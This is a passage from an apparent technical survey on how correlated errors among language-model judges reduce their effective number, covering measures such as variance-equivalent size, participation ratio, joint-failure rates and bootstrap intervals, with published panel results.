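The part before the multiplication sign is the gain from three independent voters, and the part after it is the fraction of that gain left when the voters are correlated. At ρ = 0.39, that fraction is 27%. Zhang (*Unanimously Bullish*, 2026) measured a correlation of 0.96 among the daily stock calls of Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek, which leaves less than a thousandth of the gain. Zhang puts the accuracy of their majority vote at 59.9%, compared with 64.9% for independent voters.

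The beta-binomial model fits some real votes well. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) built juries by sampling one language-model judge several times. On two collections of paired answers, predictions that assumed independence missed the jury's accuracy by a median of 7.8 and 9.3 percentage points, while the beta-binomial predictions missed by 0.8 and 0.4. Yang and colleagues estimated ρ from the votes themselves, so this tests the model's shape more than its ability to forecast. The model also fits the votes of Kohli's nine judges from seven model families. Given their mean accuracy of 67.5% and correlation of 0.391, it predicts that all nine will be right on 288 of 1,000 items and all wrong on 47. The actual counts were 290 and 51.

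But ρ does not determine a majority's accuracy, because different distributions of item difficulty can produce the same ρ. The earlier committee of nine, which faces equal numbers of easy and misleading items, has a mean accuracy of 70%, an error correlation of 0.30 and a majority that is right 69% of the time. The beta-binomial model with the same mean accuracy and correlation gives a majority accuracy of 75.6%. The variance-equivalent number is 2.7 in both cases, even though the first committee's majority is less accurate than its average member. Adding members to that committee lowers its majority's accuracy towards 50%, because the majority of a large enough committee gets every misleading item wrong.

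A common shortcut has the same weakness. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) approximates majority accuracy by treating the votes as n_eff independent ones and applying the normal distribution:

accuracy ≈ Φ(√n_eff × (p − ½) / √(p(1 − p)))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For the nine voters in the table above, the formula gives 74.0%, close to the model's 73.7%. For the committee facing misleading items, it gives 76%, which is seven points too high.

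*Cognitive Cells* (2026) notes that the shortcut also assumes only two outcomes. When many answers are possible, wrong votes can split among them, so the correct answer can win with a minority of the votes. Starting from the majority's observed accuracy is therefore safer. Kohli's panel was right on 72.0% of items, while three independent judges with the same average accuracy would be right on 75.2%. Interpolation gives the panel an accuracy-equivalent number of about 2.2 independent judges.

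### Eigenvalue measures

The variance-equivalent number uses only the mean correlation, which can hide a cluster of near-identical members. Two other measures use the whole table of pairwise correlations, a k × k matrix with ones on its diagonal. Its eigenvalues λ₁, …, λ_k add up to k and are the variances of k uncorrelated patterns that make up the members' standardized errors. If the members are independent, every eigenvalue is 1. If they are identical, one eigenvalue is k and the rest are 0.

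The simpler measure is k/λ_max, where λ_max is the largest eigenvalue. If every pair has the same positive correlation, λ_max is 1 + (k − 1)ρ and the measure equals the design-effect formula. If correlations differ between pairs, k/λ_max can be lower than the formula's result but never higher. Suppose three of nine judges are copies of one another and the other six are independent. The mean correlation is only 0.083, so the design-effect formula gives 5.4, but λ_max is 3 and k/λ_max is 3. A large gap between the two results is a sign of clustering. The results are almost the same for Kohli's judges, whose λ_max of 4.17 gives 2.16, compared with 2.18 from the design-effect formula.

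The participation ratio measures how evenly the variance is spread over the patterns:

PR = (λ₁ + … + λ_k)² / (λ₁² + … + λ_k²) = k / (1 + (k − 1)q)

where q is the mean squared correlation. This is the design-effect formula with each correlation squared, and squaring shrinks them: a correlation of 0.4 counts as only 0.16. The participation ratio is therefore usually the larger number. Kohli's correlations have a mean of 0.391 and a standard deviation of 0.111, so q is 0.165 and the ratio is about 3.9.

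Squaring also removes the sign of each correlation. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* shows the effect with two panels of four judges, who label items on which people are evenly split between two answers. In the first panel, judges A and B always agree, as do C and D, and the two pairs are unrelated. In the second, B always contradicts A, and D always contradicts C. Both panels have eigenvalues of 2, 2, 0 and 0, so both have a participation ratio of 2. The second panel splits two against two on every item, which matches the human split. The first panel is unanimous on half the items, so its average is wrong there.

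The two panels differ in how their error patterns line up with the average. If every member has the same error variance σ², then

Var(average error) = (σ²/k) × (λ₁b₁ + … + λ_k b_k)

where b_j measures how closely pattern j matches an equal-weight average, and the b's add up to 1. A pattern in which all members err in the same direction survives averaging, and one in which half err upwards and half downwards cancels. The participation ratio keeps the λ's and discards the b's.

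The participation ratio can mislead even without negative correlations. Suppose one panel has two unrelated pairs of identical judges, and another has four judges, every two of whom correlate at 0.5. The participation ratio is 2 for the first panel and 2.29 for the second, so the second looks more diverse. But the second panel's average has 25% more squared error, and its variance-equivalent number is 1.6, compared with 2 for the first.

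### Effective size in people

On some questions people disagree for good reasons, and an answer key with one correct label per item hides this. If 60 of 100 people choose one label, 30 a second and 10 a third, a right-or-wrong count treats the second and third labels as equally wrong. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* compares a panel with the full distribution of human labels and expresses the result as a number of people. Its 32 models labelled 1,000 items in each of three tasks from ChaosNLI. Kohli also used this collection, in which 100 people labelled every item. Two of the tasks (MNLI-m and SNLI) ask whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The third (αNLI) asks which of two hypotheses better explains what happened between two observations.

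One measure matches the error in the label frequencies. Let h be the shares of people choosing each label on an item, and let E be the squared distance between the panel's shares and h, averaged over items. If m people each draw a label at random from h, their expected squared distance is (1 − Σh²)/m. On the 60–30–10 item, that is 0.54 for one person and 0.18 for three. With J as the average of 1 − Σh² over all items, the panel's human-equivalent size is

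ν_MSE = J / E

The other measure, ν_H, is the number of such simulated people whose errors would have the same participation ratio as the panel's. The simulated people's errors are almost uncorrelated, so m of them have a ratio close to m, and ν_H differs from the panel's own ratio by only about 1%.

| The same 32 judges | MNLI-m | SNLI | αNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective votes, from right-or-wrong errors (n_eff) | 1.97 | 2.23 | 2.00 |
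| People, by distributional error (ν_MSE) | 2.30 | 3.75 | 3.44 |
| People, by spectral diversity (ν_H) | 4.24 | 6.46 | 6.50 |
| Items on which all 32 were wrong, out of 1,000 | 38 | 8 | 4 |

Much of the difference between the first and third rows comes from squaring the correlations. Applying the participation ratio to the right-or-wrong errors gives 3.54, 4.38 and 3.79, which accounts for 40% to 70% of the difference. The rest comes from comparing judges with the human distribution. More judges would add little. An unlimited panel with the same average variances and covariances would reach a ν_MSE of only 2.39, 3.99 and 3.66.

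Someone who wants to estimate how divided people are on a question should use ν_MSE, because it measures the error in that estimate. Spectral diversity is a less dependable guide. Among panels of equal size on MNLI-m, ranking by participation ratio gave nearly the same order as ranking by distributional error (rank correlations of 0.96 to 0.98), but on αNLI the correlations were only 0.22 to 0.42. Most of that mismatch arose because the participation ratio standardizes every judge's errors and so ignores how far each judge is from the human distribution. Dividing each panel's error by its members' average error raised the αNLI correlations to at least 0.94.

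Both human-equivalent sizes depend on the reference labels. With five human labels per item instead of 100, ν_H on MNLI-m fell from 4.24 to a median of 3.35, because a mistake in the reference adds the same error to every judge. The sizes also depend on the task. A different set of 32 judges, rating online comments for toxicity, was equivalent to 2.84 people by spectral diversity but 1.49 by distributional error.

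### The all-wrong rate

Although n_eff stays near 2, the last row of the table ranges from 38 items to 4, partly because the judges were more accurate on αNLI. The all-wrong rate, β, is the share of items on which every member is wrong. For k independent members, each with error rate q, β would be qᵏ.

β is the natural measure for a safety check in which any reviewer can block a release. A dangerous item gets through only if every reviewer misses it, so the check's failure rate is β among dangerous items. The votes themselves may give no warning. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, note that a unanimously wrong panel looks the same as a unanimously right one. Kohli's nine judges were all wrong on 51 items, and on 29 of these they all gave the same wrong label.

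Solving qⁿ = β also turns β into an effective number, n = ln β / ln q, which is 2.6 for Kohli's panel. This number can differ more from the variance-equivalent number when failures are rare. For example, a random pair of Knight and Leveson's programs counts as 1.96 programs by variance but 1.55 by joint failure.

In a committee of two, the error rates and the error correlation determine β. With unequal error rates e₁ and e₂, the earlier formula for joint failures becomes

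β = e₁e₂ + ρ√(e₁(1 − e₁)) √(e₂(1 − e₂))

Improving one member can therefore raise β, if its remaining errors are on items the other member also gets wrong. *SpecLook* (2026) reports such a case with two models that answer questions about images. Showing the second model a shared view of the image cut its error rate from 18.7% to 15.5%, but the error correlation rose from 0.43 to 0.54, and the share of questions that both models got wrong rose by 0.41 percentage points.

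### Why pairwise correlations cannot determine β

With three or more members, error rates and pairwise correlations no longer determine β. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves this with two sets of three judges. Suppose that there are four equally common kinds of item:

| Kind of item | Wrong judges in the first set | Wrong judges in the second set |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | A, B and C |
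| 2 | A and B | C |
| 3 | A and C | B |
| 4 | B and C | A |

In both sets, each judge is wrong on half the items and any two judges are both wrong on a quarter, as if they were independent, so every pairwise correlation is 0 and n_eff is 3. But the three judges in the first set are never all wrong on the same item, while those in the second are all wrong on a quarter of items. Three fully independent judges would all be wrong on an eighth.

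The second set has the worse β but the better majority vote, which is right on three quarters of items, compared with a quarter for the first set. No calculation from pairwise correlations could tell the two sets apart.

Chen measured how much this matters using 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 were wrong on 17 of 330 competition problems from the MATH-500 collection, so β was 0.052. To see what β the pairwise data would predict, Chen fitted a model in which each language model has a hidden, normally distributed score on each problem and answers wrongly if the score falls below a threshold. The scores have one component in common. Chen matched the strength of that component to the pairwise errors (through the tetrachoric correlation, an estimate of the correlation between hidden scores), which gave a predicted β of 0.021. Giving every pair its own correlation raised the prediction only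 to 0.023.

For all 67 models, the observed rate was about 2.5 times the prediction, with a 90% interval of 1.7 to 3.4. There was no discrepancy for two models, but it grew with the size of the committee. Chen attributes this to problems that every model gets wrong. If a share s of problems is of this kind, and k models otherwise err independently with probability r, then β = s + (1 − s)rᵏ, which never falls below s. In the model with normally distributed scores, β keeps falling towards zero as members join.

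The evidence is limited because the observed count differs from the prediction by only about ten problems. A few mistakes in the answer key could explain some of that difference, because every model that correctly solved a problem with a wrong key would be marked wrong. Chen also left out models that reason at length before answering, so the 5.2% does not describe the strongest systems. The same pattern also appeared in 63 competitive-programming problems, where all 18 models failed on five, about three times as many as predicted.

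### The ceiling on choosing among answers

A rule that picks one member's answer can't be right when every member is wrong, so its accuracy is at most 1 − β. This ceiling applies to majority votes, weighted votes, routers, which choose a model for each question, and cascades, which run a cheap model first and a stronger one if the first model's confidence appears low. On MATH-500 the ceiling was 94.8% and the best single model scored 83.6%, so routing could have added at most 11.2 percentage points.

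Rules that construct a new answer can exceed the ceiling. If one score is a point too high and another is a point too low, both are wrong but their average is right. Pooling probabilities can have the same effect. If one model gives 50% to answer A and 40% to C, and another gives 50% to B and 40% to C, C can win even though neither model ranked it first. *Quantifying Diversity of Thought* (2026), which studied pairs of language models, found that correct answers recovered this way contributed a negligible amount in practice.

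A vote can fall well short of a high ceiling. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions, but the majority was right on only 84.3%. The best single model scored 90.5%. The majority did worse partly because the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. β is also a poor guide to voting because adding a member can never raise it, even if the new member guesses at random.

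Guessing can make β almost meaningless on multiple-choice tests. On 130 multiple-choice science questions from GPQA-Diamond, Chen found none that all 52 models got wrong. Even if every model had picked one of four options at random, the chance that all 52 would miss a given question would be less than one in a million. When Chen removed the options and asked for free answers, all 18 models were wrong on 10 of 79 questions. The smaller number of models may account for some of that increase.

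### A confidence bound on β

Joint failures are often few, so an estimate of β needs an interval. If the whole committee fails on K of n independently drawn items, K follows a binomial distribution, and the Clopper–Pearson method gives exact limits. The upper limit of the 95% interval is the value of β at which K or fewer joint failures would have a 2.5% probability. The lower limit is the value at which K or more would have that probability. For 17 joint failures in 330 problems, the limits are 0.030 and 0.081.

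Which limit matters depends on the decision. Chen uses the lower limit to bound the benefit of routing or voting, because if β is at least 3.0%, no rule for picking among the models' answers can exceed 97.0% accuracy. Someone relying on a safety check needs the upper limit, since β could be as high as 8.1%.

With no joint failures in n items, the one-sided upper limit at 95% confidence comes from solving (1 − β)ⁿ = 0.05:

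β ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

For Chen's 130 science questions, this gives an upper bound of 2.3% (2.8% for the two-sided version). Showing that β is below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 items with no joint failures. In a safety check, those items must all be dangerous and similar to the ones reviewers will face in use. The bound does not cover an attacker who searches for items that fool every member.

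The table matches each use to its measure. The values for Kohli's nine judges include some calculated here from the published averages.

| Use | Measure | Nine judges |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging scores | Variance-equivalent number, k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ) | 2.18 |
| Majority vote | Accuracy-equivalent number, from the majority's observed accuracy | 2.2 |
| Detecting a cluster of similar members | k/λ_max, compared with the variance-equivalent number | 2.16 |
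| Describing the variety of error patterns | Participation ratio | 3.9 |
| Estimating how people's answers divide | Human-equivalent size, J/E | 2.3 to 3.8 for the panel of 32 |
| Safety check that any member can trigger | β among dangerous items, with its upper limit | 5.1% of all items |
| Deciding whether routing or voting is worth trying | 1 − β, minus the best member's accuracy | At most 23 points |

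## Computing error correlation from labelled items

Every measure in the table above except the human-equivalent size is computed from the same record of which members were wrong on which items. The computation takes a few lines of code. Most of the judgement goes into choosing the items and interpreting the correlation.

As an example, two judges, A and B, each choose one of four answers on 1,000 items. Each judge is wrong on 100 items, including 40 that both get wrong.

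### Items, answer key and error matrix

The items should be a random sample of what the committee will judge in use, because ρ depends on the mix of items as well as on the members. For example, a panel that will grade ordinary customer-service replies needs a test set of ordinary replies, with each kind in roughly the proportion the panel will see.

The answer key has to be final before anyone looks at the verdicts. Suppose a researcher rechecks only the 40 items on which both judges contradict the key, and decides that the judges were right on ten of them. Each judge's errors fall from 100 to 90, joint errors fall from 40 to 30, and the error correlation drops from 0.33 to 0.27. This recheck could only remove joint errors, because it skipped the items on which both judges agreed with a mistaken key. A fair recheck covers every item or a random sample of them.

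Ties in the key need a rule at this stage too. Kohli found 28 items among 3,000 on which two labels had equal support from the 100 human annotators, and switching all 28 to the other label changed n_eff by at most 1.3%. The key also shouldn't come from the committee's members or from models closely related to them, so Kohli used the original RewardBench, a collection of paired answers, instead of RewardBench 2, some of whose labels came from GPT-4o and Claude.

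The error matrix has a row for each item and a column for each member, with a 1 where the member's verdict differs from the key and a 0 elsewhere. For numerical scores, the entry is the member's score minus the correct score. Kim and colleagues calculated these differences for language models that rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions, using their own hand ratings of 450 pairs as the correct scores.

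For right-or-wrong verdicts, any two columns reduce to four counts:

| | B wrong | B right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wrong | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| A right | 60 | 840 | 900 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

If the judges erred independently, they would both be wrong on 0.1 × 0.1 × 1,000 = 10 items, but they are both wrong on 40.

### From four counts to an effective number

The phi coefficient is the ordinary correlation between two columns of zeros and ones. With error rates q_A and q_B, and a joint error rate q_AB, it is

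φ = (q_AB − q_A q_B) / √(q_A(1 − q_A) q_B(1 − q_B))

For judges A and B, the phi coefficient is (0.04 − 0.01)/0.09 = 0.333. A committee of k members has k(k − 1)/2 pairs, and the mean of their phi coefficients is the ρ in the design-effect formula. If all ten pairs in a committee of five have the same phi as A and B, the effective number of judges is 5/(1 + 4 × 0.333) = 2.14.

The whole table of correlations is worth printing along with the mean. The 21 judges in *SynthAVE* had a mean correlation of 0.36, which makes them worth about 2.6 independent judges. Correlation was much higher within model families, but this barely raised the mean because only about a tenth of the 210 pairs came from the same family.

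### What other statistics would have given

Judges A and B are both right or both wrong on 88% of items. This doesn't show that they are near-duplicates, because two independent judges with the same error rates would match on 82% of items just by both usually being right.

**Error consistency.** Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, removed this effect when they studied whether people and image-recognition networks fail on the same pictures. Their statistic takes the agreement beyond chance as a share of the most there could be:

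κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Here κ is (0.88 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.33, the same as phi, and the two are always equal when the error rates are equal. In that case, *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) interprets κ as the probability with which B would have to copy A's result, right or wrong, to produce the same overlap if B otherwise decided independently. If B copied a third of the time, about 33 joint errors would come from copying and 7 from chance, for a total of 40.

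**Unequal error rates.** Suppose a third judge, C, is wrong on 300 items, including all 100 that A gets wrong. The overlap is as large as these error rates allow, yet phi is only (0.1 − 0.03)/√(0.09 × 0.21) = 0.51, and κ is 0.41. Pohle, Dimitriadis and Wermuth (2024), in *Measuring Dependence between Events*, reject phi as a measure of dependence for this reason. They prefer statistics that reach 1 here, such as Cole's coefficient, which divides the covariance by the largest value it could take. In records of a smallpox epidemic in Leicester in 1892–93, 2 of 199 vaccinated patients died, as did 19 of 158 unvaccinated patients. Phi between vaccination and recovery is 0.23, and Cole's coefficient is 0.83.

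Their objection matters for describing how two judges are related, but not for computing n_eff. The variance of an average depends on the covariance, and phi is that covariance in standard units. Judges A and C count as about 1.3 independent judges even at maximum overlap, because C makes 200 errors that A doesn't. But a phi of 0.51 between judges of very different accuracy doesn't mean that they work half independently.

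**Agreement when both are wrong.** The statistics so far treat all wrong answers alike. Kim and colleagues used the share of joint errors on which both judges give the same wrong answer. If A and B match on 30 of their 40 joint errors, this share is 75%, against a chance level of a third. The chance level depends on the number of options, so values from different tests are hard to compare. It was 12.7% on the second leaderboard that Kim and colleagues studied, where most questions had ten options. The statistic also doesn't measure how often the judges are wrong together, since it would still be 75% if they had matched on 3 of only 4 joint errors.

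Still, wrong answers are more likely to win a vote when they match. Suppose that two of five judges are right and three are wrong. If the three share a wrong answer, it wins three votes to two. If they give three different wrong answers, the correct answer wins with two votes to one for each of the others. If they choose at random among three wrong options and a coin settles ties, the correct answer wins five times in nine. Phi is the same in all these cases, so for items with several options it is safer to run the vote itself on the labelled items than to rely on phi. With only two options, this problem does not arise because all wrong answers match.

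**CAPA.** Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, built a statistic that counts different wrong answers as disagreement and also uses the probabilities that models assign to each option. They call it chance adjusted probabilistic agreement, or CAPA:

CAPA = (O − E) / (1 − E)

O = average over items of Σ p_A(o) p_B(o), summed over the options o

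E = p̄_A p̄_B + (1 − p̄_A)(1 − p̄_B) × average of 1/(m − 1)

Here p_A(o) is the probability that judge A gives to option o, p̄_A is the average probability that A gives to the correct option, and m is the number of options. O is the chance that the two judges would give the same answer if each sampled its answer from its own probabilities. E is the same chance for independent judges who spread their errors evenly over the wrong options.

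When only verdicts are available, the chosen option gets a probability of 1. For A and B, O is 0.84 + 0.03 = 0.87, E is 0.81 + 0.01/3 = 0.813, and CAPA is 0.30. CAPA would be 0.36 if all 40 joint errors matched and 0.14 if none did, but phi would be 0.33 in either case.

Probabilities help when two models are nearly undecided. A model that gives two options 49% and 51% is almost identical to one that gives them 51% and 49%, but the two vote for opposite answers. Probabilities can also mislead. Two identical judges that always put 60% on one of two options and are right 60% of the time never cast different votes, so their phi is 1, but their CAPA computed from probabilities is 0.04. For a committee that counts votes, CAPA should use the votes.

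The **tetrachoric correlation** is the correlation between the hidden scores in Chen's model of joint failures. For A and B it is 0.61, nearly twice phi. It is meant for models built on such scores, not for the design-effect formula, where using it instead of phi would lower the effective number of five judges from 2.14 to 1.45.

The opposite mistake is just as serious. An early version of Chen's analysis used the mean phi of 0.53 in the hidden-score model instead of the tetrachoric correlation of 0.78. The model then predicted that all 67 language models would fail together on 0.16% of problems, so the observed rate of 5.2% was 32 times the prediction. With the tetrachoric correlation, the observed rate was 2.5 times the prediction.

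| Statistic | Independent judges, each wrong on 10% | A and B | A and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement (both right or both wrong) | 82% | 88% | 80% |
| Phi | 0 | 0.33 | 0.51 |
| Error consistency (κ) | 0 | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| Agreement when both are wrong | 33% | 75% | 75% |
| CAPA | 0 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| Tetrachoric correlation | 0 | 0.61 | 1 |

The last column assumes that A and C also match on three quarters of their joint errors. This pair has the lowest raw agreement, even though their errors overlap as much as possible.

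### An interval for n_eff

Another sample of 1,000 items would have given a somewhat different correlation, and bootstrapping estimates how different. Each repetition draws 1,000 rows of the error matrix at random with replacement, so some items appear twice and others not at all. Rows stay whole because the calculation measures the overlap between judges. Each repetition then recomputes n_eff, and the range of uncertainty is the middle 95% of the results from 10,000 repetitions.

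For A and B, the interval for phi runs from about 0.24 to 0.43. If the mean correlation of the five judges were equally uncertain, their n_eff would lie between 1.8 and 2.6. The interval for the mean is usually narrower, because it averages over ten pairs. Kohli's interval for the n_eff of nine judges on 1,000 items was 2.07 to 2.31.

The number of items needed depends mainly on how many joint errors they contain. Kohli's estimate settled at 200 to 300 items, but those judges were wrong on about a third of them, so a typical pair had nearly 40 joint errors in 200 items. Judges A and B would need 1,000 items to have as many. Two judges with the same phi who were wrong on only 1% of items would have three or four joint errors in 1,000.

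Klein and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 items and an accuracy of around 75%, never above 90%. With 400 items, their 95% interval for a true κ of 0.5 was still about 0.2 wide. Estimates are also too low when accuracy is near perfect, because κ is zero whenever one judge in a resample has no errors. Klein and colleagues reanalysed a ranking of 52 image-recognition models by their error consistency with people, and every model's interval overlapped with its neighbours'. Small differences in correlation are an unreliable basis for choosing committee members for the same reason.

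Items often come in clusters, such as five questions about one document, and the bootstrap should then resample whole documents. The most extreme case is repeated answers to the same question. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, collected about 350 answers per model to each of 529 estimation questions, and resampled each question together with all its answers. The errors of one model's answers to the same question correlated at about 0.9. By Kish's formula, treating every answer as a separate item would make the interval for a model's mean error about 18 times too narrow.

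Resampling rows shows how the same judges would do on other items of the same kind, but not how the results would change with different judges. Phi for pairs of Kohli's judges ranged from 0.16 to 0.60, so a committee of two from that panel could have an effective size of anywhere from 1.25 to 1.72 judges. Using more pairs doesn't solve this, because each judge appears in many of them and the pairs aren't independent. Chen formed all 455 possible trios from 15 models and tested whether voting helped more when the correlation was lower. The ordinary bootstrap interval was about a third as wide as one that left out each model in turn, and the wider interval included zero.

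Drawing members with replacement doesn't solve the problem either, because it puts copies of the same judge on one committee, and copies correlate perfectly. Leaving out one member at a time shows how much the result depends on each member, but measuring how a new judge's errors would correlate with the others' requires verdicts from that judge.

### Testing independence with and without difficulty

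A shuffle test checks whether A and B err independently. Each shuffle of B's column places its 100 errors on random items. Over many shuffles, the number of joint errors averages 10 with a standard deviation of just under 3, so the observed 40 is far outside the range expected by chance. For a larger committee, the test shuffles each column separately and compares the mean phi with the observed one. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a value at least as large as the observed one.

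With enough items, this test rejects independence for almost any real committee. At 1,000 items, a phi of about 0.06 between two judges is significant. Yet five judges with a mean correlation of 0.06 are still equivalent to about four independent ones, so the size of ρ matters more than the p-value.

The shuffle also can't tell why the judges fail together. Eckhardt and Lee's model of separately written programs showed that differences in difficulty are enough to cause joint failures. Suppose that 200 of the 1,000 items are hard:

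| Items | Number | Errors by each judge | Joint errors | Expected if independent | Phi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 200 | 80 | 39 | 32 | 0.15 |
| Easy | 800 | 20 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.03 |
| All | 1,000 | 100 | 40 | 10 | 0.33 |

A stratified shuffle moves B's errors only among items of the same difficulty. Each judge keeps its 80 errors on hard items and 20 on easy ones, and the joint errors average 32.5. Difficulty explains 22.5 of the 30 joint errors beyond chance. About 2% of stratified shuffles reach 40 joint errors, which is modest evidence that A and B share something besides difficulty.

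The correlation to put into the design-effect formula is still 0.33, the marginal correlation over the whole mix, because shared errors on hard items make the committee fail whether or not their cause is known. The lower correlations within difficulty levels help with diagnosis, such as deciding whether to look for a fault in the judges' common instructions. Someone who tested A and B only on hard items would find a phi of 0.15 and calculate an n_eff of 3.2 for five such judges, when their n_eff in ordinary use is 2.14.

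Fortuna and Bertalanič show that the within-question correlation and the marginal correlation can differ widely. They asked teams of up to thirty copies of one language model to estimate quantities that nobody could look up exactly, and measured errors in powers of ten. After subtracting the model's average error on each question, they found that the remaining errors of teammates were practically uncorrelated (−0.01 to 0.03, depending on the model). Across questions, the full errors of two copies correlated at 0.91. Averaging thirty answers reduced the typical error by a median of only 1.7%, because all thirty were off in the same direction on the same questions. A researcher using only the within-question correlation would count thirty independent members, but the marginal correlation gives an n_eff of 1.1.

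In that study, answers from two different models correlated at 0.59 across questions, so much of a question's difficulty is shared between models, but some is specific to each.

#### Choosing a measure of difficulty

The stratified test controls for difficulty only as well as its groups separate easy items from hard ones. Kohli sorted items into three groups by how much the 100 human annotators disagreed. Shuffling within the groups gave a mean phi of 0.06, compared with the observed 0.391, and none of 10,000 shuffles came close to the observed value. Kohli's conclusion that shared difficulty alone cannot explain the correlation is too strong, because items within a group still differ in difficulty, and the items people disagree on may not be the ones that language models find hard. Using ten groups instead of three doubled the share of the panel's accuracy shortfall that difficulty explained,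 from 6.8% to 13.5%, though most of the shortfall remained unexplained.

An alternative is to estimate difficulty from the members' own errors. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) did this in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* using item response theory, a method from educational testing that gives each item a difficulty and each test-taker an ability. They applied it to 72 language models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. Most of the correlations that earlier methods had found shrank sharply, and some became slightly negative.

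But this method can hide the dependence it is meant to measure. Jo and colleagues trained 40 random forests, each of which averages many decision trees, to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. When they analysed the forests alone, the errors looked uncorrelated, because the method classed items that all the forests got wrong as hard. When they added other kinds of predictor that did well on some of those items, the correlation among the forests appeared.

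They also prove that a flexible enough definition of difficulty can explain away any correlation. If each item has a separate success probability for each member, set to 1 if that member was right and 0 if it was wrong, no correlation remains after accounting for difficulty. A finding of "no correlation beyond difficulty" therefore depends on how the analyst defines difficulty. Jo and colleagues advise choosing a definition on theoretical grounds before looking at the data, and repeating the analysis with several reasonable definitions. It also helps to estimate difficulty from outside the committee, such as from human error rates or from models that aren't members.

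### Common mistakes and their signs

The most useful check is to compute n_eff directly from the error matrix, by dividing the members' mean variance by the variance of the row averages. If the members have similar error rates, the result should be close to the n_eff from the mean phi. A large gap usually means the wrong statistic went into the formula.

| Mistake | Sign |
|---|---|
| Correlating verdicts or scores instead of errors | The correlation changes sharply once the answer key is subtracted |
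| Misreading members' replies automatically | Errors pile up in long replies, and accuracy jumps when a person reads them. Chen's first program misjudged one model's accuracy by 26 points |
| Taking the key from a member | That member makes almost no errors, and its relatives do unusually well |
| Mixing runs with different prompts | Errors correlate more within a run than between runs. For one model in Fortuna and Bertalanič's data, this produced a correlation of 0.65 between teammates that vanished once they compared answers within runs |
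| Letting a few extreme scores dominate | The correlation drops when ranks replace the scores. Between models' average errors on each question, Fortuna and Bertalanič's figure fell from 0.83 to about 0.65 |
| Treating clustered items as independent | The interval widens when the bootstrap draws whole clusters |
| Using too few errors | In some resamples a member has no errors, and phi is undefined |
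| Estimating difficulty from similar members | Correlation within levels vanishes, then returns when outside models help to set the levels |
| Applying the interval to other committees | Leaving out one member moves n_eff outside the interval |

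## What has been measured in panels of language-model judges

In published studies, panels of nine to 32 language-model judges were equivalent to about two to three independent judges. The results differ on whether such a panel is still worth using. In Kohli's data, the best single judge roughly matched or beat the panel of nine, but the panel of 21 in *SynthAVE* was more accurate than any of its members.

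### Nine judges on four tasks

Kohli tested nine judges from seven companies: GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, Llama 4 Maverick and Llama 4 Scout, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Qwen3-32B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Each judged 1,000 items from each of the three ChaosNLI tasks, drawn in equal parts from items with low, medium and high human disagreement. The correct label was the one most of the 100 human annotators chose. Each judge also compared 1,000 pairs of answers from RewardBench, where each pair had one fixed correct choice.

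| | MNLI-m | SNLI | αNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean error correlation | 0.391 | 0.354 | 0.328 | 0.440 |
| n_eff of the nine judges | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 | 1.99 |
| Accuracy of the panel's majority | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Accuracy of the best single judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% | 95.5% |
| Predicted accuracy with independent votes | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% | 99.5% |

The effective number of votes hardly changes between tasks, although the panel's accuracy ranges from 72% to 93%. Adding judges doesn't change it much either. The 32 judges in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* also came to only about two effective votes on the ChaosNLI tasks.

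Kohli reran the MNLI-m items with a reworded prompt, with the labels in reverse order, and at a higher temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more random. The effective number stayed between 2.15 and 2.18. Asking the judges to write out their reasoning lowered it to 1.94, and the panel's accuracy fell to 69.2%. The correlation is therefore not specific to one wording. But each rerun made the same change for all nine judges, so the reruns don't show whether a panel would do better if its members read different prompts.

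### The gap to independent voting

On MNLI-m, the panel was 22 points less accurate than Kohli's simulation of independent voting predicted. Kohli first tabulated how often each judge gave each label, separately for each correct label (entailment, neutral or contradiction) and each of the three levels of human disagreement. The simulation drew nine independent votes per item from these tables and repeated this 10,000 times. For every way the votes can split, such as 9–0 or 6–3, it recorded how often the majority was right. The predicted accuracy is the average over these splits, weighted by how often the real panel split each way.

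That weighting makes the 94.0% hard to interpret. The real judges were unanimous on 32% of items, but nine independent judges who are each right 67.5% of the time would be unanimous on only about 3%. Calculated directly, the independent judges' combined accuracy is 86.8% if all the wrong votes on an item go to the same label, and 94.5% if they split evenly between the two wrong labels. The panel's shortfall on MNLI-m is therefore between 15 and 22 points, and allowing for item difficulty would probably reduce it.

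How much it would fall is uncertain, because human disagreement is only a coarse measure of difficulty. Even with ten levels of disagreement instead of three, difficulty explained at most 34% of the gap on any dataset. Reweighting the votes recovered little of the gap.

### How much of the correlation comes from the items

An ambiguous item can make a panel look wrong when its answer is defensible. If 45 of 100 annotators choose "neutral" and 40 choose "entailment", nine judges who all choose "entailment" are scored as making the same error. Of the 51 MNLI-m items that all nine judges got wrong, 22 had no label that half the annotators chose. Across all 51, an average of 35% of annotators gave the same answer as the panel.

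Ambiguity doesn't account for most of the correlation. On the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, n_eff rose only to 2.67. N_eff was lowest on RewardBench, where the answer key does not depend on a divided vote.

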